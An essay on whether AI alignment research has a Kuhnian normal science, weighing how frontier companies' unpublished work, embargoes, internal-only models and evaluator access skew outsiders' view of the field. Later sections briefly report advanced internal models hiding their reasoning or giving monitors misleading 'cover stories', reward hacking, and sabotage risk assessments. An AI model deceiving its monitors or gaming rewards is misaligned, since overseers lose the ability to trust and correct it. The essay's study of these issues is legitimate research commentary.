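# Unpublished research at frontier AI companies and whether alignment already has a normal science

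## What normal science is and how outsiders look for it

Alignment research is the work of making AI systems pursue the aims that their developers and users intend. Much of it happens inside a few frontier companies (those that train the most capable general AI models), chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Writers on the field often call it pre-paradigmatic, meaning that its researchers have not settled on common problems, methods or a stock of solved cases from which everyone learns. They mostly base this judgment on published work, but the companies publish only part of what they do. A field without settled, routine work may therefore look much the same from outside as a field whose routine work stays unpublished.

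The historian of science Thomas Kuhn introduced the vocabulary of normal science in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) and revised it in a 1969 Postscript. The revision changes what an outsider should look for.

### Electricity before and after Franklin

According to Kuhn, there were almost as many views of electricity in the first half of the eighteenth century as important experimenters. They did real experiments, and most read one another's work, but they disagreed about which effects were basic. One group started from attraction and the electricity produced by rubbing, treated repulsion as a kind of mechanical rebound, and put off studying conduction. Another took attraction and repulsion to be equally basic and had just as much trouble with conduction. A third thought of electricity as a fluid running through conductors, so they could explain conduction but struggled to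 explain many attractions and repulsions. Almost none of the early compilers mentioned that chaff drawn to a rubbed glass rod bounces off again, because the bounce seemed mechanical to them.

Several of the fluid theorists then tried to bottle the fluid, which led to the Leyden jar, a device that stores electric charge. Benjamin Franklin's success in explaining the jar was the best argument for his theory. The theory didn't cover everything; for example, Franklin could not fully explain why two negatively charged bodies repel each other. But it gave electricians a common view of which experiments were worth doing. They stopped arguing over foundations, built special equipment and studied a few phenomena in much greater detail. Kuhn dates the change to sometime between 1740 and 1780.

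Charles Coulomb's measurements of electrical force are an example of the new kind of work. Earlier investigators had measured electrical attraction with devices such as the pan balance, but their results were neither consistent nor simple, and nobody could use them. Coulomb had a theory, which he used to decide what apparatus to build. His result, an inverse square law, surprised no one, and several of his contemporaries had predicted it.

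Normal science is research that builds on a past achievement without questioning it. Kuhn compares it to puzzle-solving. Someone doing a jigsaw knows that a solution exists and knows the rules, which are to use every piece, keep the plain sides down and force nothing. If the picture does not come out, the solver is at fault. Many important problems are not puzzles in this sense. Kuhn's examples are a cure for cancer and a lasting peace, which may have no solution.

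### What the members of a field share

Kuhn used "paradigm" in too many ways in the first edition. One sympathetic reader counted at least twenty-two. In the Postscript he separated two main senses. The wider one, which he renamed the "disciplinary matrix", covers everything that explains why members of a group communicate easily and make similar judgments: formal laws, favoured models (such as gas molecules as tiny billiard balls), values such as accuracy and consistency, and solved problems. The narrower sense, which he thought was deeper, covers the solved problems alone. He called these "exemplars".

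Kuhn's argument for exemplars starts from a student who has learned Newton's second law, f = ma, but cannot yet use it. For a body in free fall, the law becomes mg = m(d²s/dt²), where s is the distance fallen. For a simple pendulum of length l at angle θ, it becomes mg sin θ = −ml(d²θ/dt²). For a gyroscope, it takes a form that is hard to recognise as the original. The student learns to find the right version by working problems until a new situation looks like an old one. This is why students often report that they understood a chapter perfectly but could not do the exercises. They lacked what Kuhn, borrowing a phrase from Michael Polanyi, calls tacit knowledge, the skill and judgment that people pick up by doing the work and that nobody has fully written down.

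Working scientists extend a field in the same way. Galileo saw that a ball rolling down one slope and up another behaves like a pendulum. Huygens treated a solid pendulum as a collection of Galileo's idealised pendulums. Daniel Bernoulli then worked out the speed of water running out of a tank by treating it as a case of Huygens's pendulum. The law "Actual descent equals potential ascent" covers all three problems, but Kuhn argues that it is nearly useless to anyone who does not know them. An outsider could read all of a field's stated principles and still lack its practitioners' ability to see a new problem as like one they have already solved.

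Writers on alignment tend to overlook a second revision in the Postscript. Kuhn had first said that a field matures when it acquires a paradigm. He now held that the early schools have paradigms too, and that a maturing field acquires a different kind, one that identifies solvable puzzles and gives clues to their solution. He added that a paradigm belongs first to a group of practitioners and only then to a subject. So we need to ask which groups in alignment have a paradigm and whether it supports puzzle-solving, not only whether the field has one.

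### The outward signs

Kuhn thought a historian could identify a mature community's paradigms fairly easily by looking for the standard illustrations that recur in its textbooks, lectures and laboratory exercises. He gave other signs of maturity. Researchers stop writing books that build the subject from first principles and write short articles for colleagues. They start specialist journals and societies and claim a place in the curriculum. They also largely agree on when somebody has solved a problem.

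All of this requires work to circulate among practitioners. Students can learn from the same exemplars only if someone shares them. A short article can skip the foundations because its readers already know them. Kuhn requires many members of the profession to accept a solution, so they must be able to see it.

Kuhn considers the loss of the general reader part of how a science matures. Franklin wrote his book on electricity for anyone who might be interested, but before the end of the eighteenth century laymen needed electrical research translated for them. Kuhn also acknowledges that a working scientific community can be hard to see. The phage group, for example, was a community of biologists who studied the viruses that infect bacteria. To find it before it became famous, a historian would have to trace conference attendance, draft manuscripts, private correspondence and links among citations.

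Work that outsiders cannot follow, though, is different from work they cannot obtain. Anyone with enough training could read Coulomb, but training does not give an outsider access to a company's internal documents.

Journals and societies are also less useful than they were as signs of a paradigm, because a field can now found a journal for the prestige. Kuhn claimed that they accompanied a field's first paradigm only until they acquired a prestige of their own.

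### Who calls alignment pre-paradigmatic

In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth quotes Kuhn's passage on optics before Newton, when each writer had to build the subject afresh, and says it fits alignment very well. He warns that newcomers will spend a lot of effort explaining their frames, tools, agenda and strategy to people who do not share them. This is useful testimony, but his advice is for independent researchers, who might well have this experience regardless of what was happening inside a company's team.

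In a guide for newcomers on the Alignment Forum, a site where researchers post and discuss their work, Chin gives a more basic reason: researchers have no agreed description of the problem. Work gathers around particular researchers and organisations, each with its own formulation. Chin notes that some people prefer the term "non-paradigmatic" because they think the field may never converge. The guide is some years old (its example of a surprisingly impressive language model is GPT-3), but the complaint persists. According to *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), "value alignment" still has no agreed meaning, even though major AI firms now employ alignment teams.

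The label also appears in a textbook. *AI Safety is Challenging*, a chapter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, calls the field "still pre-paradigmatic" because researchers disagree about its core problems and main threat models (how AI would come to do catastrophic harm). Some expect AI systems to take over, while others expect humans to lose control gradually. Textbooks are one of Kuhn's signs of maturity, but this one describes its field as immature, so counting textbooks without reading them can mislead.

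This disagreement proves less than it seems to, on Kuhn's own account. Chemists in the early nineteenth century worked productively with constant proportions and combining weights while they disagreed, sometimes vehemently, about whether atoms existed. After Franklin, electricians split over whether there were one or two electrical fluids, concluded that no experiment could decide the matter, and kept working. How much a community needs to agree on depends on the work its members do. Two researchers might hold opposite views about AI takeover and still accept the same experiment as a good test of whether a model deceives its users.

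Disagreement about what counts as a solution would be far more damaging, but the public evidence on it is limited. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, coded a pilot sample of ten alignment papers. None of them cited an independent replication, a third-party audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. The uncertainty is large because the sample was small and had only one coder. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of papers citing such a check runs from zero to 27.8 per cent. The coding also covers only what the papers report, so it would miss a colleague's replication that went unmentioned.

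*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), a blog post that sets out its author's intuitions, is more optimistic. It describes models as becoming better aligned on several measures as they become more capable, though not by enough to match the higher stakes. One measure is how well models comply with the written specifications for their behaviour. Steady improvement of this sort looks like normal science, but Kuhn observed that competing schools also make progress by their own standards. A rising score therefore counts as progress for the whole field only if rival groups accept the measure.

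Most outsiders have to work from public material, and the more careful ones say so. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* is the third in an annual series. Its reviewers processed every alignment paper on the preprint server arXiv, every Alignment Forum post and a year's worth of Twitter. They organised roughly 800 links, spent about two hours on each entry, and warned readers that they were specialists in almost none of it. The review is a serviceable guide to the published field, but it cannot include methods that no company has described in public.

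### Does Kuhn apply to a field that builds things?

Arguably, this is the wrong standard for alignment, because alignment researchers want to produce a safe artefact and Kuhn was writing mainly about people who want to understand nature. He said that the institutional signs do not carry over to medicine, technology and law, which exist to meet an outside social need. He also said that scientists can choose problems that look solvable, while engineers must often take on problems because they are urgent, whether or not the tools exist. By that description, alignment researchers are in the engineers' position.

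Navaie strengthens the objection, though his purpose is to propose better standards of evidence. Most AI researchers try to show that a system can do something, while alignment researchers have to show that a system will not do certain things, even when someone is trying to make it. Navaie finds the nearest models in safety engineering, such as commercial aviation, where designers aim for a probability of catastrophic failure below one in a billion per flight hour. He does not propose that figure for alignment, which lacks the failure statistics and well-defined failure modes needed to make it meaningful. But the comparison suggests that a mature alignment field might have accepted tests, known ways of failing and agreement on how much evidence is enough, which would make it more like aircraft certification than physics.

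The objection works against anyone who counts journals and societies, but it does less damage to the rest of Kuhn's account. Engineers also learn from worked cases and need to agree on whether a design has passed. An urgent problem with no assured solution can still contain smaller problems that are like puzzles. Measuring how a given drug affects a given tumour is often a puzzle, even if curing cancer is not. The useful things to look for in alignment are therefore exemplars, shared standards for a solution, and a group of people who use them, though these are harder to observe from outside than a journal is.

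### Three claims about secrecy

The first claim is that researchers at the frontier companies already have a paradigm, with shared exemplars and standards, and do normal science within it, but keep too much of their work secret for outsiders to notice. If so, new staff at different companies should learn from much the same solved problems, and experienced staff should often be able to predict one another's results, as Coulomb's contemporaries could predict his.

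The second claim is that secrecy splits the field into company traditions, meaning sets of problems, methods and standards that people share within a company but not across companies. Each company would then resemble one of the early schools of electricians, but would be worse off in one respect, since most of the electricians could read what their rivals were doing.

The third claim is that public indicators such as paper counts, citations, textbooks and shared benchmarks will mislead people about the field's maturity if published work is unrepresentative of all the work done. Company choices, legal obstacles and many other factors determine which work becomes public, and together they act as a publication filter. Unpublished routine work would make alignment look less mature than it is, while unpublished failures and disagreements would make it look more mature.

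The extreme forms of the first two claims exclude each other, since companies cannot share all their exemplars and also share none. Moderate versions are compatible because smaller scientific communities exist within larger ones. Kuhn notes that solid-state physicists and field theorists share the Schrödinger equation but only its more elementary applications. Researchers at rival AI companies could likewise share a basic way of training and testing models but differ in everything they build on it. They could also share a paradigm in one area, such as interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model), but not in another.

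The third claim is compatible with any of these arrangements. If there is a hidden paradigm, outsiders who deny that one exists are mistaken, so the first claim implies at least part of the third. But the third doesn't imply the first, because someone could show that the public record is badly skewed and still not know whether the missing part contains a paradigm, several company traditions, or more of the same confusion.

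## What frontier companies leave unpublished, and why

Companies leave research unpublished in several ways and for several reasons, and these tend to remove different kinds of work from the public record, so outsiders can infer something about what is missing. The gaps matter more than they would have ten years ago because AI companies now do a growing share of safety research, as Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* points out.

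Insiders who describe their employers' publication policies usually talk about safety research, which includes work against misuse and everyday harms as well as alignment, and some talk about research of every kind. Their accounts are therefore often only indirect evidence about alignment research.

### Seven kinds of missing work

The simplest case is a finished result that a company decides not to release. Former researchers told the Financial Times that Google DeepMind had held back work showing weaker performance by Google's own models, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. Outsiders then don't see the result and may never learn that anyone studied the question. If managers hold back results because they look bad, the published papers will give too favorable a picture.

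Other papers come out late. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) recounts the same newspaper's report that DeepMind had put a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. Such an embargo would matter very little to a historian looking back in ten years. But anyone judging the field today would be at least six months behind on the embargoed work, and a team elsewhere might spend those months on an experiment that had already been done.

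A lot of work never becomes a paper. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a post by a participant in MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, gives the example of engineering that builds heavily on published methods. Researchers may think a small improvement to a process doesn't deserve a write-up, even though many such improvements can add up to real progress. Much of Kuhn's normal science is work of this kind. A company team could spend a year on it and publish nothing, without anyone deciding to keep it secret. Unwritten routine work could therefore do more than deliberate secrecy to make a mature field look immature.

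Some knowledge is tacit, so no document could convey it. In *Career Update*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini (2025) explained that he preferred a company to a university partly because he was better at implementing something well than at advising someone else on how to do it. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers, some of whom spoke of "research taste", the ability to tell which ideas are worth trying. A newcomer can learn some of these skills by working with Carlini, but probably not by reading his papers.

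Companies also share some things only with one another. In March 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed an agreement, drafted by an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, to exchange information about threats, vulnerabilities and new capabilities. *On closed-door AI safety research* quotes a former member of OpenAI's technical staff as saying that breakthroughs tend to "diffuse around informally". The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that the two companies were close to a deal to test each other's models. Because such exchanges are private, researchers at three companies might all know that a method fails while the public literature still treats it as promising.

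Some work is public, but the usual searches miss it. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* carries experiments, open-source tools, risk assessments and the findings of a pilot exercise in which Anthropic and OpenAI evaluated each other's models. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, assessed the risk that Anthropic's own models would act harmfully on their own initiative and contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic released the report with an internal review and an independent one by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Navaie found no outside checks of this kind in his sample, but someone who counted only journal and conference papers would miss this one.

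Finally, a paper can be fully public and still describe a model that outsiders can't use. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) mentions that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. Other mathematicians could check that proof by computer without the model. But an alignment result is usually a claim about how a model behaves, so outsiders often need the model to check it.

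Only withholding or delaying research requires someone to decide against publishing it, so a company with no secrecy policy might still leave most of its work unpublished.

### What OpenAI staff have said

In July 2025, after leaving OpenAI, Calvin French-Owen wrote that many people there were developing safety systems, with more focus on practical risks such as hate speech, self-harm, bioweapons and prompt injection (text planted to hijack a model) than on theoretical ones such as AI systems that seek power. He added that most of this work was unpublished and that OpenAI should do more to publish it.

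He had spent just over a year at the company while it grew from 1,000 to 3,000 people, which put him in the top 30 per cent of staff by tenure (Willison, 2025, *Reflections on OpenAI*). But nobody in a company growing that fast sees all of its research. He was also defending OpenAI against readers who thought it neglected safety, and unpublished work is convenient for a defender because readers cannot check it.

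Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, disagreed in an online discussion of the post. Gao wrote that OpenAI publishes most of its research on existential risks (human extinction or something comparably bad), but that there isn't much of it, and that the unpublished work is usually about practical risks.

French-Owen and Gao could both be right. Suppose OpenAI ran 100 safety projects, 90 on practical risks and ten on existential ones, and published 20 of the 90 and seven of the ten. It would have left 73 projects unpublished while publishing most of its work on existential risk. These numbers are invented, and neither man gave real ones.

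The exchange also doesn't show how much alignment research is missing, because alignment falls on both sides of Gao's line. Stopping a model from cheating on a coding test is alignment research, but it is also ordinary product work, and staff might well classify it as practical. Gao has said that people at OpenAI see it as a plus when a safety project also makes models more capable. Such projects could make up a large part of the company's alignment research without anyone counting them as work on existential risk.

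Staff also disagree about whether there is pressure not to publish. Gao reported never having met resistance to publishing research that draws attention to existential risk. Steven Adler, a former employee, replied that he had met it on a few projects. Gao then conceded that he was unusually willing to ignore incentives, and that people he trusted had told him about cases of blocked work that were probably genuine. This concession deserves more weight than his original remark because it goes against his own experience.

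*On closed-door AI safety research* adds two anonymous accounts from former OpenAI employees. A policy researcher said that publishing had become harder over the past few years and involved more steps, and that it was much harder to publish a problem without a solution. A former member of technical staff said that OpenAI's since-disbanded Superalignment team had mostly been free to publish. The two accounts may describe different periods and subjects. A communications department has more reason to worry about a paper on policy than about one on training methods.

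The accounts show that OpenAI leaves some safety research unpublished and that some staff have met resistance, but they provide far too little evidence to estimate how common either is. Former employees may remember their worst disputes, and current employees may be the ones who get along with the reviewers or are careful about what they post under their own names.

### Google DeepMind's review process

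In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced stricter vetting and more bureaucracy for research papers to protect its competitive edge. The newspaper cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Researchers had to convince several staff members before publishing, and "strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months. Former researchers said DeepMind had become particularly cautious about papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look less capable or less safe than rivals such as GPT-4.

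According to Nolan, DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing research and was updating its policies so that its teams could keep contributing to the wider field. That reply is compatible with everything the scientists alleged. Many articles have since repeated the allegations, but they are based on one newspaper investigation and should count as one piece of evidence, though a fairly strong one because seven people contributed to it. We don't know how many alignment papers the embargo affected.

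Sherwood News notes that DeepMind reportedly also held back research that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models. A company that cared only about beating OpenAI would have been glad to publish that research. Managers seem to have been weighing more than trade secrets, and perhaps they wanted to avoid a public quarrel in which OpenAI's researchers looked for flaws in Gemini.

Carlini had given a first-hand account a month before the newspaper published its own. He had spent seven years at Google, mostly studying how people can attack machine learning systems, and was leaving for Anthropic. He wrote that getting papers approved had become considerably harder over several years, and he blamed DeepMind's leadership, not his colleagues or immediate managers. He said the leadership did not share his belief that research on security and on flaws in machine learning should be open by default. Nor,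 he said, did they share his belief that scientists should write papers for other scientists, without the promotional tone of a press release or the hedging of a legal brief.

Carlini kept publishing, but he explained that he had managed it only by forcing papers through regardless of the rules. Someone counting his papers would have seen no sign of trouble with DeepMind's review process. A more junior colleague might have dropped the same project at the first objection, and a paper count would not have shown that either. Carlini chose not to describe the particular disputes, so it is hard to tell how often they were over secrets and how often over wording. He worked on security and privacy, which overlaps with alignment but is not the same.

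There is little sign that DeepMind loosened its rules in 2026. In August of that year, Nolan reported an analysis by Zeki Data, which tracks where researchers work. It found that DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, said the decline coincided with tighter publication rules. The timing is weak evidence that the rules caused the decline, since current and former staff also mentioned low morale, large offers from Meta and Microsoft, and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they went public.

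### Case-by-case choices at Anthropic

Anthropic's staff describe a more open company that still publishes selectively. *On closed-door AI safety research* reports that in late 2023 a prominent member of Anthropic's technical staff said the company's policy was to publish safety research even when doing so hurt it commercially, but that it did not publish everything. The paper's author had the impression that Anthropic decided case by case, weighing the benefits of publication against the commercial cost and the risk of misuse, and leaned towards publishing. More recently, another lead researcher there said that people were "generally very free to publish things" but that teams often compared a result's usefulness with the effort of writing it up.

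Carlini had reached a similar view before he joined, after more than twenty hours of conversations with people at every level of the company. As he understood it, Anthropic doesn't consider training the best models or designing products to be research, and doesn't publish that work. It publishes its safety work, which it does consider research, because safety should not be a competitive advantage. He acknowledged that he had received special treatment and could not promise that others would get the same assurances. He also said that some staff have the job of building known good practice into the product, and that not all of them should be publishing.

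Staff who apply known methods to a new model are easy to overlook because they would produce few papers even if their company let them publish everything. If alignment has a routine side, much of it is probably their work.

The evidence for Anthropic's openness comes from two anonymous employees and one incoming employee, all of whom had reasons to think well of the company. This evidence is consistent with the large amount of research on Anthropic's blog, but readers cannot tell from the blog how much the company left unpublished.

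### Which motives have evidence behind them

The least dramatic explanation for unpublished research is the effort of writing it up. A good paper takes weeks that a team could spend on the next model, and Anthropic's researchers say they make exactly this comparison. *On closed-door AI safety research* also discusses more calculating motives, but concludes that the time required and the incremental nature of much of the work probably explain most of what goes unpublished.

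Research may also go unpublished because companies reward other work more. Gao thinks OpenAI cares more about real-world impact than academic publication, so staff gain more by putting a safeguard into a product than by writing about it for academics. This is one person's account of one company, but it would explain French-Owen's observation without assuming secrecy.

The Financial Times report supports rivalry as an explanation, and so does evidence from the self-driving car industry. In an April 2025 study, Sandhaus and colleagues interviewed people who work on self-driving cars and found them reluctant to share crash data because they saw safety knowledge as private knowledge that gave a company an edge. One interviewee called the data "the new gold". However, buyers of AI services have much less reason to pay extra for a lower chance of global catastrophe than car buyers have to pay extra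 for a car that is less likely to crash, because the risk of catastrophe falls on everyone whichever company they choose. Rivalry should therefore mainly affect alignment work that also makes a product better. For example, a reliable way to stop models from reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating instead of doing the task) would be worth a lot of money.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses a mathematical model to show why companies are tempted to withhold findings that make AI more capable. Each company gains by reaching a powerful system before its rivals, but none could get ahead if they all published these findings immediately. Gan notes that real companies release findings with a lag and keep some private. The model covers only capability findings, so it applies to alignment research only where the two overlap.

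There is good evidence that concern about reputation is a reason for not publishing, but much of it comes from outside alignment. Adler's testimony is the most relevant, and DeepMind has reportedly been cautious about unflattering comparisons. WIRED reported, from four sources, that OpenAI's economic researchers complained the company had grown "more guarded" about publishing findings such as how many jobs AI might replace. Landymore recounts in *Closed Book* that at least two employees left over this. One was Tom Cunningham, who went to METR, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*. If a company will hold back a paper on unemployment because it looks bad, it could presumably do the same with a paper on deceptive models, but nobody has shown that the same people review both.

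Outsiders find fear of misuse the easiest motive to accept. Detailed instructions for bypassing a released model's safeguards would help criminals immediately. Some interpretability research may also suggest ways to make models more powerful. The 2023 Anthropic account suggests that the company does weigh this danger, although there is no public count of the papers it has withheld. Fear of misuse is also a convenient motive to give, because a company that wanted to keep a useful technique from its competitors could truthfully say the technique might be misused.

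Legal worries are a plausible reason for not publishing, but the evidence is circumstantial. Carlini's complaint about legalistic hedging suggests that lawyers influenced at least the wording of papers at DeepMind. In September 2026, an antitrust suit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of coordinating to slow AI development, as reported in AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The suit isn't about sharing research, but it gives company lawyers a reason to be nervous about contact between rival safety teams. Those teams might then hold some exchanges privately or stop them altogether.

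An unusual reason to withhold research is to keep AI models from training on it. Companies train models on public text, which includes papers about AI systems that lie or resist control. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, uses the term "self-fulfilling misalignment" for the possibility that a model learns from such text that AI systems behave badly and then behaves badly itself. A company could instead filter its training data. Turner does not want pessimists to stop sharing their opinions, partly because a little self-censorship would hardly change a training set of trillions of words. No company is known to have withheld a paper for this reason.

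*On closed-door AI safety research* also suggests several subtler motives. For instance, a company might hold back a safety method until regulation made it valuable, or hide one that worked but cost too much to use, so that critics couldn't ask why the company wasn't using it. These motives are still speculative, as the author acknowledges.

Work that goes unpublished for lack of time is mostly competent but dull, while worry about reputation keeps failures unpublished, so the two motives bias the public record in opposite directions. The testimony suggests that the effort of writing up work is the most common reason for not publishing, but a few important suppressed failures could matter more than hundreds of missing write-ups.

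### Companies do publish bad news

Frontier AI companies do publish some of their unflattering results. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each released accounts of their own models misbehaving in tests or in training, some of them embarrassing. Anthropic's alignment team, for example, lists an investigation of unintended actions by its models during evaluations. Bowman and colleagues had already concluded in 2025 that the risk from Anthropic's deployed models was very low but "not fully negligible".

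These publications refute the sweeping claim, but not the narrower one that companies choose which bad news to release. Some incidents are hard to keep quiet because they have victims who can talk. Mills reports that unreleased models were responsible for several of the industry's most shocking safety events, including a hack of Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models. When an alignment method fails in an internal experiment, there are no victims to report it, and its inventors may be happy to forget it.

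The former OpenAI policy researcher's remark suggests one way to look for selection in what gets published. If reviewers are kinder to problems that come with solutions, then the problems companies publish should come with solutions more often than all the problems they find. Checking this properly would require a list of the studies companies had started, like the registers for clinical trials, but AI companies keep no such public register.

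### Models that outsiders cannot use

A company that publishes every paper its staff write can still leave outsiders behind by keeping its best models to itself. By late 2026 this was a large part of the problem. Mills, citing more than two dozen sources, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and were struggling to make them safe enough to release. People inside and outside the companies were debating whether to stop releasing frontier models and use them only internally, and whether to train new ones at all.

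Researchers had expected something like this. In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues interviewed 25 people from frontier companies, universities, other businesses and nonprofits. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. Of the 20 who clearly addressed whether companies would release models that could meaningfully speed up AI research, half expected companies to keep the models internal, a fifth expected public release, and the rest thought it would depend on factors such as the company.

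The most common reason for holding a model back, raised in 12 interviews, was that releasing it would help competitors. Participants in ten interviews cited the shortage of computing power, since chips that serve customers cannot run experiments at the same time. One participant estimated that $100,000 worth of computing might do research worth $1 million in salaries. Participants in six interviews worried about security or about rivals copying the model. Financial pressure to sell, which favors release, came up in ten interviews. A startup founder said that companies have to keep raising money and showing growth, and that holding a model back is expensive.

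The sample was small and far from random. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and about one in seven agreed. Many of the participants were recruited through personal contacts or because they had written about AI that improves itself. Only one researcher developed the categories of reasons. The interviews are better evidence of how well-placed people reason than of how common each opinion is, but the reporting from 2026 makes the majority view among those interviewed look sensible.

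When the best models stay internal, outside researchers can't repeat experiments on them. They can try the same method on a weaker public model, but success there may not carry over. Mills's sources say that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write out a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. A monitoring technique that depends on reading a model's reasoning might pass every test on a public model and fail on one of these. An outsider's accurate report of the public results could therefore easily mislead readers about frontier models.

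A later release may not solve the problem either, because the public version can be a different model. One of Field and colleagues' participants expected companies to train a large model, keep it in-house, and sell cheaper models trained to imitate it, a process called distillation. Outsiders experimenting on a cheaper model would then be studying only a model derived from the one the company's staff use.

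Unpublished research also makes it harder for external teams to choose problems, because they have to guess which difficulties matter at the frontier and which of them companies have already solved. They may repeat finished work, or avoid an obvious question because they assume someone at a company is already working on it.

Access to stronger models may also partly explain why company researchers and academics differ in outlook. The company researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed regularly discussed AI that improves itself, and their leaders encouraged them to. Academics were more sceptical, and one said that raising the subject could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". One participant attributed the confidence inside companies to first-hand experience of how fast models had improved. But people who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to join a frontier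 company, and companies want to impress investors, so insiders are not necessarily right when they disagree with outsiders.

Some of Mills's inside sources thought the problem of controlling the most advanced models was fixable, while others were unconvinced and wanted companies to stop training new ones. Kuhn's puzzle-solvers take it for granted that a solution exists, but not everyone with access to the unpublished work assumes this about controlling the most advanced models.

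The barrier isn't complete. Companies can release tools that work on any model, as Anthropic did with Petri, an open-source program in which AI agents build test situations for other models. Internal models may also reach the public after some months, in which case outsiders are only delayed in studying them. That delay could grow, because OpenAI has adopted new safety requirements that might slow its releases, and Anthropic has said it may hold models back even when this costs it money. Holding back a dangerous model is easy to defend, but it lengthens the period in which only employees can study it.

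### Letting evaluators in

The main changes in 2026 concerned outside evaluators, who might study unreleased models on everyone else's behalf. In September, six AI and chip companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, the accord commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties. An audit can establish that a company follows its procedures, but whether it adds to the scientific literature depends on what the auditors are allowed to publish.

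That month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" a few days later. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people familiar with the talks who said both companies had privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators working inside their offices would carry secrets to rivals. Proposed precautions included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. The second precaution would also make it harder for one person to compare how two companies do alignment research.

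Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that both companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October, but that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish. It kept the right to review and approve reports by new firms while those firms learned how its models work.

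Even a good contract would leave some difficulty. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that the information needed to judge a model's risk can overlap with what companies regard as crucial intellectual property, which leads to arguments and redactions. A description of how a company trained its model might be both a trade secret and the best available explanation of the model's behavior. OpenAI told Reuters that it usually removes secret details but does not seek to approve whole reports, and that evaluators may tell readers when it has made large cuts.

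## What counts of published papers miss

Counting papers is the easiest way to study a field from outside, and several groups have done this for AI safety. Most counted safety research broadly, so alignment is only part of their totals. Their results also depend heavily on where they looked for papers.

### Papers and posts from the companies

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) covers papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. The three researchers, who worked at a think tank called the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, went through the companies' websites by hand and searched arXiv for papers with certain safety terms in the title and a first author from one of the companies.

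They found 80 papers and put each in a single category. Thirty-one were about improving human feedback, meaning better ways to train models on people's judgements. Nineteen were about mechanistic interpretability, which tries to translate the numbers inside a model into concepts that people understand. Only one was about model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately give a flaw in order to study it. None were about multi-agent safety (the risks when AI systems interact) or control (ways to keep a model from doing harm even if it is misaligned).

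These figures are out of date, but they still show how a careful search can miss papers. In the comments on Stein-Perlman's *IAPS* (2024), a forum post about the count, the Google DeepMind researcher Arthur Conmy wrote that it had missed about half of the company's output on mechanistic interpretability. Delaney replied that most of the papers Conmy listed had none of the search terms in their titles and that DeepMind's website did not link to them. He did not add them, because correcting the list for only one company would have made it inconsistent with the others.

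Conmy also listed two DeepMind blog posts that he considered as good as Anthropic's "Circuits Updates", which the count included. Delaney explained that he had followed each company's own labels, and Anthropic labeled the updates as papers on its website. The comparison between the two companies therefore depended partly on how each labeled its work.

The zero for multi-agent safety in the summary table is misleading for similar reasons. DeepMind had a team called Game Theory and Multi-Agent, and it had published Melting Pot, a set of tests for how AI agents cooperate. This work fell outside Delaney and colleagues' criteria because, for example, a paper's first author worked elsewhere or its title lacked the right words. They warned readers about this.

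Finke (2026) used a quicker method in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* A Google model judged, from titles alone, which items were about safety among 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from DeepMind's publications page. The estimated safety share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind and fell at Anthropic. Finke called Anthropic's decline the biggest surprise in the data and concluded that the company's reputation for safety came mostly from its work around 2023.

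Readers of *How much of AI labs' research is safety?*, the version of the analysis on the forum LessWrong, soon noticed that Finke's program had covered Anthropic's main research page but not its separate alignment blog. The missing posts included work on lie detection, the evaluation exercise with OpenAI, and an open-source replication of a model organism built for practising audits. If Anthropic's researchers had begun publishing more of their safety posts on the alignment blog, the safety share on the main page would have fallen without any drop in safety work. Finke agreed that the analysis needed a second version.

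The missing replication matters more than one post normally would, because rebuilding someone else's model organism so that others can use it is the kind of work Kuhn would expect in a field with exemplars. Leaving such posts out of the count makes the field look less mature.

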